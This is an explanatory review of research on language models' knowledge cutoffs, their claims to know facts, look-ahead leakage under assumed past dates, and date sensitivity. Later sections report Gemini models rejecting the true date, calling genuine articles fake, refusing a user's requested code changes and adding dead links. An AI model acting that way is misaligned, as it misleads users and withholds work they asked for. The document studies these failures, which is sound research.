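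In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a user suspected that OpenAI was adding a sentence about October 2023 to the prompt. The user sent GPT-4o a system prompt that read only "This is a lie, don't believe it:", and the model then gave its cutoff as January 2022. This is one reply to a strange prompt, and OpenAI confirmed the added sentence only for GPT-4o mini, but it shows that a short prompt can change the cutoff a model reports.

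A model can also deny something because of the form of the question. Murray and colleagues report that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it called this incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Similarly, a model trained to decline questions about recent events might react to a date in the question before using what it knows about the event.

### How FinDendro pairs answers with claims

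*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (October 2026) measures how common such mismatches are by comparing a model's answers with its claims to know them. Its benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic values, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The researchers score economic values against the first published figure because statisticians often revise them later.

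Each fact gives four separate prompts:

1. The value question asks, for example, what US inflation was in June 2023 and offers four values.
2. The recall question offers each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess.
3. The prediction question asks the model to predict the value, and pairs each option with a claim that it already knows the outcome or does not.
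4. The dated question adds an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the month before, and to answer as the model would have then.

A model could do well on such questions without knowing much. Inflation and exchange rates often barely move from one month to the next, so repeating last month's value would be right for 47 percent of the numerical facts. The researchers exclude those facts when they measure knowledge, leaving 1,007 numerical facts. They keep all the rate outcomes, but the Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78 percent of months, so they average accuracy over increases, cuts and unchanged months. Always answering "unchanged" then scores only 33 percent. The correct value is also equally likely to be the lowest, the highest or one of the two in between. Random guessing scores about 27 percent on the remaining 1,340 "controlled" facts.

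### How much models know and how much they claim

GPT-5 answered 76 percent of the 1,340 controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only about 45 percent of them, a figure derived from the paper's breakdown of facts the model said it didn't know. Across all 2,226 facts, it claimed to know 38 percent.

The 76 percent also includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

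k + 0.27 × (1 − k)

For GPT-5 this makes k about 67 percent. The third and fourth columns below come from these two calculations and are approximate.

| Model | Correct | Known, without lucky guesses | Claimed | Correct when claimed | Correct when disclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
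| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

The paper concludes that most of these models know more than they claim to, but the adjusted figures clearly support this only for GPT-5. DeepSeek and GPT-4o claim to know about as many facts as they do, and Llama claims to know more than twice as many as it does.

A model can claim to know the right number of facts and still be wrong about which ones it knows. DeepSeek was right on 65 percent of the facts it claimed to know and 48 percent of those it said it didn't, so its claims are a weak guide to whether a given answer is right. GPT-4o separated the two groups much better, at 83 and 34 percent. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70 percent of all the facts but got only 36 and 37 percent right, not far above guessing.

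The mismatch between claimed knowledge and accuracy was largest for share prices. GPT-5 picked the right price 59 percent of the time but claimed to know it only 5 percent of the time. GPT-4o was right 33 percent of the time and never claimed to know it. For the Federal Reserve's decisions, claims and accuracy were close in all four models.

### Whether "I do not know" means "I am not certain"

In one example, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then correctly guessed 55.51 dollars. It did the same for Chevron's price in January 2006 and the yen's average exchange rate in February 2024. These answers could reflect partial knowledge rather than concealment. The options are about one typical monthly movement apart, so someone who remembered only that Intel traded in the mid-fifties could choose correctly and still truthfully deny knowing the exact price. FinDendro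 offers no option such as "I am fairly sure", so a model with a high standard for "know" would answer "I do not know" whenever its knowledge was partial.

GPT-5's results fit this reading. It was right on 95 percent of the facts it claimed to know, and it claimed nearly the same share of all facts under both wordings, 38 percent when asked to recall and 39 percent when asked to predict. A strict standard explains less of the other models' results. Between the two wordings, Llama's claims rose from 48 to 63 percent, GPT-4o's from 20 to 33 percent and DeepSeek's from 28 to 37 percent. The options are worded differently, which could account for some of this, but a model applying a consistent standard should not change its claims this much.

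GPT-5's reasons for claiming not to know a fact matter little to a researcher who wants to test forecasting. If the researcher keeps only the facts GPT-5 claims not to know, it still gets 75 percent right within the period its knowledge covers, compared with 33 percent for facts from after that period, where it has to guess or extrapolate. If 33 percent is what it achieves without knowledge, it must have had at least partial knowledge of about six in ten of the facts it claimed not to know from the earlier period. Asking for a probability would distinguish a high threshold for claiming knowledge from real ignorance better than asking whether it knows the fact. The paper acknowledges that probabilities or answers in the model's own words might give different results.

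Forced multiple choice also overstates how accurately the models would answer an open question, because recognising a price among four is easier than producing it. The accuracies for claimed and disclaimed facts combine two prompts, taking the claim from the recall question and the answer from the value question. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so some apparent mismatches could be chance differences between runs. The format may also affect answers. DeepSeek's accuracy was 54 percent on the value question but 44 percent on the prediction question, which had eight options.

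### Why Llama's knowledge seems to end in 2021

FinDendro also estimates when each model's knowledge ends and when its claims to knowledge end. It places the end of knowledge at the last quarter in which the model's accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between chance and its 2015 to 2020 level. It places the end of claims at the last quarter in which the model claims to know facts at more than half its 2015 to 2020 rate.

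| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff | Published cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

The four cutoff dates for GPT-5 nearly agree, but the model may be repeating a date from its hidden prompt when it reports its own cutoff. The hidden prompt that a developer extracted from GPT-5 gives October 2024, whereas OpenAI's documentation gives 30 September.

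Llama's dates span two and a half years. According to the paper, its accuracy falls to chance after the second quarter of 2021, yet it still reports knowledge for seven more quarters. The gap is still six or seven quarters if the threshold is set a third of the way up from chance instead of halfway. GPT-4o's gap is less certain, since the same change widens it from one quarter to six.

Llama's knowledge of news extends much later than FinDendro's results suggest. *LLMLagBench* gives October 2023 as the likely cutoff for Llama 3.1 and 3.3, although its algorithm places the last drop in performance at the start of September. Refusals can't explain the difference, because they could only make the news date too early, and FinDendro's value question doesn't allow them.

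The kind of fact tested is a more likely cause. On average, about ten news outlets reported each story behind *LLMLagBench*'s questions, so a model trained on the web has many chances to learn it. A share's closing price in a given month may appear in little more than a few data tables, so the thin coverage of recent years probably affects prices more than news. Llama could therefore have been trained on plenty of text from 2022 without retaining that year's exchange rates.

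FinDendro's sampling may also make the boundary appear earlier. Federal Reserve rate decisions make up 25 percent of its facts before 2021 but only 6 percent from 2021 on, because it includes many more economic values and share prices for recent years. Llama was right on 32 percent of the economic values and 43 percent of the controlled facts overall, so it probably did much better on the rate decisions. With a smaller share of rate decisions in the sample, its average would fall in 2021 even if it knew each kind of fact as well as before. Comparing the same mix of facts in every period would show how much of the early boundary comes from the sampling.

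Llama's claims end close to the first drop in its news score, in February 2023. It may claim to know a figure whenever it has general knowledge of the period, which would explain why its claims extend to later dates than its knowledge of financial facts. For example, it may claim to know exchange rates from 2022 because it can recall other things from that year. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

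### What an assumed past date does to the claims

People who test trading strategies on past data often tell the model to answer as of an earlier date. FinDendro imitates this with its dated question. For example, it tells the model that the date is 31 May 2023 and asks it to predict inflation for June.

| Model | Claims knowledge, no date → past date | Accuracy, no date → past date |
|---|---|---|
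| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

In three models, claims to know the outcome almost vanished while accuracy stayed the same. The instruction asks the model to answer as it would have on a day when nobody knew the outcome, so "I do not know the outcome" is the right answer in that role, and it would be unfair to call it dishonest. DeepSeek's claims increased, so it apparently didn't take on the role in the same way.

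Within the period its knowledge covers, GPT-5 labelled 99 percent of its dated answers as predictions, and 82 percent of those were right. On the same kind of question about later dates, its accuracy was 39 percent. Most of the difference is look-ahead leakage, meaning that the supposed predictions drew on knowledge from after the date they were made for, so an investor who took the 82 percent as forecasting skill would greatly overestimate that skill.

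Models trained only on text from before a fixed date would avoid this problem, and the researchers tested three families of them. Those whose size the researchers could establish have about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models often picked the first option regardless of the question. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the candidate answers, accuracy was still near chance both before and after the cutoffs. These models are too weak to show whether a large model with a strict cutoff would make honest claims.

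### Errors about the cutoff and errors about single facts

A model that is wrong about its cutoff may misjudge a whole stretch of time, which a developer can try to correct by supplying one date. A model can also be right about its cutoff but wrong about whether it knows a particular fact, and supplying a date will not fix that. GPT-5 claims knowledge up to the same quarter in which its knowledge actually ends, but it still denies knowing 46 percent of the earlier facts. Grok-4, by contrast, misstates its cutoff by about a year but still answers questions about that year.

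FinDendro's figures make it possible to roughly separate how well a model recognises periods beyond its knowledge from how well it recognises individual facts it doesn't know. GPT-5's accuracy is 34 percentage points higher on facts it claims to know than on facts it says it doesn't know. Some of that gap comes from recognising that recent periods are beyond its knowledge. Among facts from the same period, the gap shrinks to 18 points, which is a better measure of how well GPT-5 tells one fact from another. Llama's gap hardly changes, from 29 points to 28, so its claims give some indication of which facts it knows, but almost none of that comes from the period of the facts.

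*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) asks models about invented people or things, events after their cutoff, obscure facts, and values deliberately left out of a document they receive. The researchers adjust the questions about later events to each model's cutoff, and score holding back separately from asserting something false without qualification. The results can distinguish a problem with time, where a model fails only on recent events, from more general overconfidence, where it also invents details about obscure facts. The paper also cites a finding by Amayuelas and colleagues that models fail to hedge about events near their cutoff. A model's knowledge is thinnest in that period, and even a small error about the cutoff can lead it to place an event on the wrong side.

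## What changes when a model is given a date

A date in the prompt can change a model's answers, though not which facts were in its training text. It may change only the year in those answers, as in OLMo 2 1B, where van Adrichem and colleagues found that verb tenses almost never changed to match. It may also bring out facts that the model learned but does not normally use, or change its predictions about what happens next.

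Most products give the model today's date, which is later than its training cutoff, so the model should allow for events missing from its training data. Researchers and investors also give models past dates and ask them to answer using only information available by then, which requires leaving out later events that the training data covers.

### What today's date leaves out

Suppose a model's knowledge ends in May 2026 and its system prompt gives the date as 9 November 2026. The date shows that the model's knowledge is more than five months old, but not which officeholders have left since, so without a search the model can only give the same names with less confidence.

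Developers fill a few of these gaps by writing the missing facts into the prompt. One example is in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page that publishes the model's system prompt. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted them. These events came after Opus 5's published cutoff of May 2026, so the prompt gives the dates, states that Claude knows about the events "only from this notice", and tells it to confirm them if asked. It also warns that things may have changed since and tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026), who quoted the notice in August, says it is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls.

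Without the notice, Claude would be subject to another instruction in the same prompt, to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it cannot verify by searching. A user who mentioned the suspension would then get a noncommittal answer about Anthropic's own products. The instruction still applies to every later event that Anthropic has not listed. For questions about current officeholders, Claude is instructed to give the latest name it knows and warn that it may be out of date.

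Facts added to a prompt must also be kept up to date. Between the 30 October and 9 November versions, Anthropic had to replace Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the prompt's list of available models. The added facts also do not reach every user. The published prompt does not cover the API, and Anthropic explains that it is only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off.

### Newer facts that a date brings out

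Giving a model today's date helps more when the model has already learned the newer fact. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* asked 67 models which province an old address is in. It asked each question in three forms: plainly, with "as of" and a month that came after the reform, and with a phrase that named the reform. At least 20 models knew about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province for at least half of the changed addresses when the question named the reform. Fourteen of these gave only the new province for at most 11 percent of the plain questions. Adding the date raised that share to as much as 100 percent. A date contains no information about provinces, so the models must have learned the new ones in training.

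The position of the date also seems to matter. In a later experiment, the researchers used 80 addresses that left out the old province and put today's date in the system prompt, where consumer apps usually put it. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the addresses. With reasoning turned on and the question beginning with "as of" and the date, 7 of 8 models never gave only the old province. Because both reasoning and placement changed, this comparison does not show which one helped. But the researchers also report that, for most models, a date in the question worked better than the same date in the system prompt. Each result comes from a single run, and the addresses still contained the names of abolished districts, which may have suggested that the user wanted the old map.

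*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found a similar effect for officeholders in four base models with up to 8 billion parameters. It examined cases in which a model favored a former officeholder even though other prompts could elicit the successor's name. Putting a date before the question recovered the successor in 61 to 81 percent of these cases. The researchers used the correct answers to find the cases. Automatic detection methods did little better than chance, so a developer could not easily tell which answers a date would correct.

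### Effects on questions unrelated to time

A date can also change answers that should not depend on it. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following, varying only the date in the system prompt. Changing from one date to another within 2024 to 2026 typically switched 6.6 percent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about 2 percentage points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 percent of answers, about as many as changing the batch size, the number of questions processed together, which switched 4.2 percent.

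Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with dates from throughout 2024. Scores on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. The gap between two ordinary dates would be smaller, since these are the extremes of a whole year. No date was consistently better. When the researchers compared two models on the same questions, a date moved both scores in the same direction 51 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. They also tried six wordings of the system prompt on one model, and changing the wording affected accuracy about as much as changing the date.

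These shifts therefore look like ordinary sensitivity to small changes in a prompt and need not involve any belief about time. A test of how a date affects time-related answers has to account for them, as *ViAdminShift* does by including provinces that the reform left unchanged. Very implausible dates can have larger effects. Zahran and colleagues found that some dates, including one in the year 3846, lowered two Llama models' scores by up to 36.5 points, largely because the models refused to answer. Some models also refuse to accept a true date.

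### Asking a model to forget

A past date is harder for a model to handle, because it has to answer without using what it knows about later events. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, using two versions of the instruction and three kinds of question. They counted the instruction as successful if it moved the model's answer from the present-day one toward the one that fitted the earlier date.

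| Kind of question | Number | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | 82.5% |
| Word meaning | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff around 2010) | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics? (cutoff 2018) | 19.2% |

In the last example the right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have expected the pandemic that postponed the Games to 2021. The question does not mention the pandemic, so the model has to detect that its usual answer depends on a later event. The factual questions are easier because the model can recall a fact, such as who was president in 2022, without having to ignore later events. The standard for word meanings is also low, since a definition passed if it was closer to the older meaning than the model's usual definition was.

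Models trained to reason did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71 percent and OpenAI's o3 on about 51 percent, compared with 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 17 percent for GPT-4o. But each question had two options, one of which was the real outcome, so a model could succeed by recognising that outcome and choosing the other option. Doing so requires knowing what happened later. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast as someone in the past would have.

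### Prompts that make the model restate its cutoff

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests two additions to the prompt meant to improve on these results. "Self-Recall" has the model state its assumed cutoff in one short sentence before it answers. "Question-Recall" has it first state relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. Using Self-Recall and then Question-Recall generally worked best. The table shows how often the models chose the correct counterfactual answer.

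| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With "Let's think step by step" | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

These figures are not comparable with the 19.2 percent above, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff and offered more options. Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score but hardly affected GPT-OSS-120B, which already reasons before answering. The researchers suspect that step-by-step reasoning leads a model to bring up later events, which then influence the answer.

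The paper also tests Llama 3.3 70B on 900 wars, battles and other events whose years the model knew. The model was given an assumed cutoff up to nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred, so the correct answer was always no. It answered correctly 72.0 percent of the time with the cutoff instruction alone and 89.5 percent with both recall steps, though a general tendency to answer no would also raise the score. With the instruction alone, accuracy rose from 67.3 percent when the cutoff was in the event's own year to 74.9 percent when it was nine years earlier.

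*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise found more leakage when the assumed date was close to the event. In one task, the model must assume that it is 1 September 2022 and predict Meta's share price a year later. The researchers first check that the model can recall the real price, since it cannot leak a fact it never learned. They then count any prediction within 3 percent of that price as leakage, which will occasionally include a genuine forecast that happened to be accurate.

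The wording of the instruction matters too. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that models leak more later information when told to assume that today is 1 May 2009 than when told to use only information from before that date. FinDendro's dated questions used the first, weaker kind of wording. Three of its four models almost stopped claiming to know the outcomes, but their accuracy did not fall.

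### Forecasts that should not depend on the year

Leakage is harder to spot in an economic forecast, because a good forecast and a remembered outcome can look the same. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, found a way to look for it without scoring the forecasts at all. They gave a model the same economic figures under two different dates:

1. One prompt forbids any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the figures it supplies. It states that today is 15 May 2005, gives an interest rate of 3.0 percent, growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent, and asks for the interest rate a year later.
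2. The other prompt has the same figures and the same 2002 limit, but states that today is 15 February 2030.

A model that followed the limit would have no information about 2005 or 2030 beyond the figures supplied, so its forecasts should be about the same under both dates. The researchers repeated the comparison for interest rates, inflation and growth, using 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and 100 forecasts under each date. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed on all three variables, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

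One of Kimi-K2's answers shows what leakage might look like. Given the 2005 prompt, the model predicted a rate of 5.0 percent for May 2006 and justified this entirely with lessons from the 1990s. The US rate did reach 5.0 percent that month. A single answer could be right by luck, and a reader couldn't tell from the explanation whether this one was.

A model could also fail because it reacts to the number 2030 itself. As a partial check, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the knowledge limit to August 2025 and tried later dates up to 2035. The forecasts mostly varied much less than they had between real and fake dates, which makes that explanation less likely. The researchers still treat a failure as a serious warning rather than proof of leakage.

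### Pretended and real ignorance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how much the leaked knowledge helps. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had an answer before the earliest of the models' published cutoffs, and 276 got theirs after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023, and scored each forecast with the Brier score,

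(p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. If the instruction worked, models would do as badly on questions they had to pretend not to know as on those they could not know.

The instruction removed only 48 percent of the difference between the two sets. It removed 91 percent for business questions but 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn their outcomes especially well.

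The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, which was after GPT-5.1's published cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither could know. This is good evidence of leakage, but it involves only two models and relies on published cutoffs. FinDendro found that DeepSeek-V3.2's knowledge of economic figures ended just before that quarter, so the model would have needed to learn later news from other text.

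Reading a model's reasoning does not solve the problem. At least 98 percent of models' explanations for their forecasts avoided mentioning events after the assumed cutoff, but the difference in scores remained. Models trained to reason mentioned such events slightly less often than other models, but their remaining difference was larger (0.097, compared with 0.067).

### One economic snapshot in four versions

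None of these studies identifies which part of the prompt brings in the later knowledge. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, separates the date from the other clues. The test uses 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy from January 2005 to June 2026, each limited to figures published by then. A model reads a snapshot and produces eight hypotheses about the market, each with a direction. A "bearish" hypothesis predicts a fall. Jia prepares every snapshot in four versions:

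| Version | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Revealed | The figures, the true date and other context that could identify the period |
| Date only | The figures and the true date, without the other context |
| Masked | The figures alone |
| Transplanted | The figures with a date shifted by 66 months |

Jia compares 11 crisis months, from the financial crisis, the start of the pandemic and the 2022 inflation, with the 36 months of 2013, 2014 and 2017, which were calm. The gap is the share of bearish hypotheses in the crisis months minus the share in the calm ones. Two effects follow from it:

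date-trigger effect = gap with date only − gap when masked

transplant effect = gap by supplied dates − gap by true dates

In a hypothetical example, a model that sees the date is bearish 70 percent of the time in crisis months and 30 percent in calm ones, a gap of 40 points. Without the date, it is bearish 50 and 35 percent of the time, a gap of 15 points. Some gap is reasonable even without the date, because figures from a crisis look bad. The date-trigger effect is the remaining 25 points.

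The transplant effect compares the same set of answers sorted by supplied date and by true date. A 66-month shift can label calm figures from March 2014 as September 2008, a crisis month. If the model is bearish whenever the label gives a crisis month, regardless of the figures, the gap between crisis and calm months will be larger when the answers are sorted by supplied date. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest transplant effect, at 49.5 points.

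Removing the date is not always enough to stop leakage. For GPT-5.4 mini, the other context added 19.4 points to the gap, more than the 14.4 points the date added. In a test that compared only the revealed and masked versions, both increases would have appeared to come from the date.

### Measured cutoffs and model generations

The table gives both effects in percentage points for eight of the 15 models.

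| Model | Date trigger | Transplant | Measured cutoff | Published cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 45.0 | October 2025 | January 2026 (reliable) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.4 | 18.7 | September 2025 | August 2025 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.7 | 34.6 | December 2024 | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 49.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 (reliable) |
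| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7 | 24.2 | May 2024 | January 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3 | 1.6 | April 2024 | None |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | 0.8 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Jia measures a model's cutoff by giving it only a month and asking, usually 20 times, which way the market moved. The measured cutoff is the last month for which the model offers a recalled outcome more than 10 percent of the time. Jia reports a cutoff only for the 12 models whose answers were right more often than chance. Seven of these have a published cutoff, and for five of the seven the measured cutoff was three to eight months earlier. This could be because the training data contained little about recent months, or because the models were trained to decline questions about them, which would also reduce how often they offer an answer.

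The months after a model's measured knowledge cutoff also serve as a control. Adding the date should change little for these months, because the model has no memory of them to trigger. In the 13 models with a usable result, the share of bearish hypotheses moved by at most about 7 points. A true date after the cutoff apparently has little effect on a model's economic outlook, although dates covered by its training data can have a large effect.

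All six models from 2026 showed both effects, as did four of the five from 2025. None of the three 2024 models with a usable result showed a date-trigger effect. Size does not explain the pattern, because Llama 3.1 70B showed neither effect, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, showed both. But all the 2024 models are versions of Llama, so their results could reflect how Meta trains models rather than when it trained them.

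Jia relies more on a comparison within one company, between Qwen3-30B-A3B and the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The date-trigger evidence is weaker than it looks, because the older model's plausible range (−10 to 24 points) overlaps the newer model's (12 to 35). Their transplant ranges (−14 to 18 and 24 to 46) do not overlap, so the two models do seem to differ. Among the 12 models with measured cutoffs, the date-trigger effect appeared in every model whose knowledge extended to May 2024 or later and in none of the others. The cause is unknown, but it could be the newer training text or a change in training methods that came with it.

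### How the way a model is served changes the result

Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, a technique called quantization. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at different precisions, the date-trigger effect was 19.3 points in the 8-bit reference version and 17.2 in a 4-bit version, but only 5.6 in a 16-bit version, too small to distinguish from zero. The transplant effect and the measured cutoff were about the same in all three versions.

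The drop came from the masked prompts, where the 16-bit model was more bearish about crisis months even without a date. Jia considers this borderline evidence because the two 16-bit runs differed a lot. It is still a reason to report numerical precision with the result and to be careful when comparing models that different companies serve.

Reasoning settings can make part of the test impossible. Users cannot turn off reasoning in Kimi-K2.6, and when Jia asked the model to date the 258 masked snapshots, it reached its 16,384-token limit before answering on 256 of them. The software that parses the answers can also distort the results. Accepting replies with a misplaced comma changed one model's measured date-trigger effect by 5.8 points.

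### Knowing a period without recalling the outcome

A model given the date September 2008 may recall that the market fell afterward, or it may know only that this was a time of bank failures and fear, and write gloomy hypotheses to match. The transplant effect cannot distinguish between the two, since either kind of knowledge would affect the answers even when the date is attached to the wrong figures. In the models with the strongest effects, 86 to 100 percent of the transplanted answers did mention the supplied year, and up to 77 percent referred to recognisable events.

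Better evidence comes from models that recall outcomes without using them. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right market direction for 68 percent of the months before its cutoff, and Qwen3-30B-A3B for 67 percent, but neither became reliably more bearish when given a crisis date. Jia also compared individual months in four models and found that the date effect was not generally larger for months whose outcomes a model readily recalled. It was concentrated in crisis months whose outcomes the model recalled.

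This suggests that recall of outcomes is not enough to produce the effect, and that what the model associates with the period matters. Recall may still play a part, because models are most likely to have learned the outcomes of crises. Most of the evidence comes from one task, although Jia also found the date-trigger effect in all three models tried in a smaller test on government bond yields.

Checking whether a model can state what the market did next is not enough when testing a trading strategy on past data. A model that fails this check may still associate 2008 with a crisis, and a date in the prompt may be enough to make it recommend selling.

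## When a model rejects evidence of the date

When researchers give a model a past date, they are asking it to pretend that date is current. Google's Gemini models have sometimes treated the true date as a pretence too, even after users supported it with news articles, screenshots and search results.

### Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model through early access and told it the date, but it denied that the year was 2025. According to his account, quoted in *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, the model "kept inventing reasons" why he must be trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and images from after its training, it called them fake. It claimed that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, and cited tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as proof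 that those were AI-generated too.

Karpathy later realised that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool, so all the model's evidence about 2025 had come from him. Once he turned it on, the model ran its own searches and accepted the date. BusinessGhana reports that it confirmed headlines he had already shown it, including Warren Buffett's investment in Alphabet and a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and apologised for "gaslighting" him. It blamed its "internal clock". It expressed surprise at items including the Philadelphia Eagles' Super Bowl win in February 2025, which came just after its published cutoff.

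This was one unusual session. Karpathy thinks he had an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt. He does not say whether that prompt contained an old date. If it did, his statement conflicted with the developer's, which usually deserves more trust. That could explain why the model rejected his claim at first, but not why it reported signs of forgery in genuine pictures. It seems to have assumed that the pictures were fake and then looked for details to support that.

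### Doubtful reasoning and correct answers

Users had already argued with Gemini 2.5 about the date. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user told the model that the date was 3 April 2025. Its visible reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, listed four explanations: a typo, a user who really believed it was 2025, a test, and a computer clock set to the wrong year. It rated the typo most likely and left out the correct explanation, that the model's own date was wrong. The answer then told the user that it was 3 April 2024.

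Gemini 3 Pro often gave the right answer even when its reasoning was wrong. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 blog post, Jeff Kaufman describes asking the model who led the US Department of War. It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had concluded that search results from 2026 mentioning a second Trump term suggested "alternate reality or satire". When Kaufman asked which language models were the most advanced, the reasoning described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, although both existed. When he asked about a radio and video show that the vice president had hosted, the reasoning described the results as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that the model was being tested on how it handled information about the future.

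The prompt in that last example gave the current date as 12 February 2026, and the model treated this as further evidence for its suspicion. The inference has some basis, because someone building a test set in 2026 would also put a 2026 date in the prompt. So a developer can't necessarily remove the doubt by supplying the date.

Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it used extra time and tokens. The doubts may also matter less than they seem to. Copying an officeholder's name from a search result is an easy task that the model could do without reasoning. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that visible reasoning is often an unreliable account of how a model reached its answer, mainly on tasks of this kind.

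In other cases the doubt affected the work. A user in the thread *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* gave a Gemini model a picture of a software log from January 2026. The model treated the date as a bug, tried to fix it, and would not make the changes the user wanted. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Google's coding agent added references to a website, all with dead links. The agent explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. This is weaker evidence, because models also invent links for other reasons and the agent gave its explanation only afterward.

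A model can accept the current date and still treat earlier events as future ones. The user who started *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* had asked for comments on a long document. Gemini correctly gave the current date as 3 April 2025, but it classed fires in January 2025 and policies from January to March as future events, and objected that the document described them as past. Better evidence of the date would not have fixed this error, because the model already had the date right.

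### How often it happens, and in which models

Anecdotes like these cannot show how often this happens, because people post the strangest conversations. In *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested for it systematically by giving models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. A second model read each response and its reasoning and judged whether either expressed doubt that it was really 2026. The team calls this behaviour "date confusion", and the score is the share of responses that show it.

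A model can therefore get a high score and still write good summaries. The score also doesn't apply to everyday use, where many prompts contain no date. Every document in the test was dated at least eleven months after the January 2025 cutoff of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The team found date confusion in both of these models and says other models lack it. The comparison models were GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 and a version of OLMo, so this finding does not cover Claude or OpenAI's main commercial models. The newest Gemini model tested was 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 could behave differently, particularly if its training text includes much of 2025.

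Google DeepMind's study acknowledges the problem, but Google's advice to developers addresses it only indirectly. Google Cloud's *gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional, the model may fall back on its training data. The guide suggests telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth. That advice is meant for invented contexts, whereas in date confusion the model mistakes a real context for an invented one. The instruction might still help, but the model would then follow a false document as readily as a true one.

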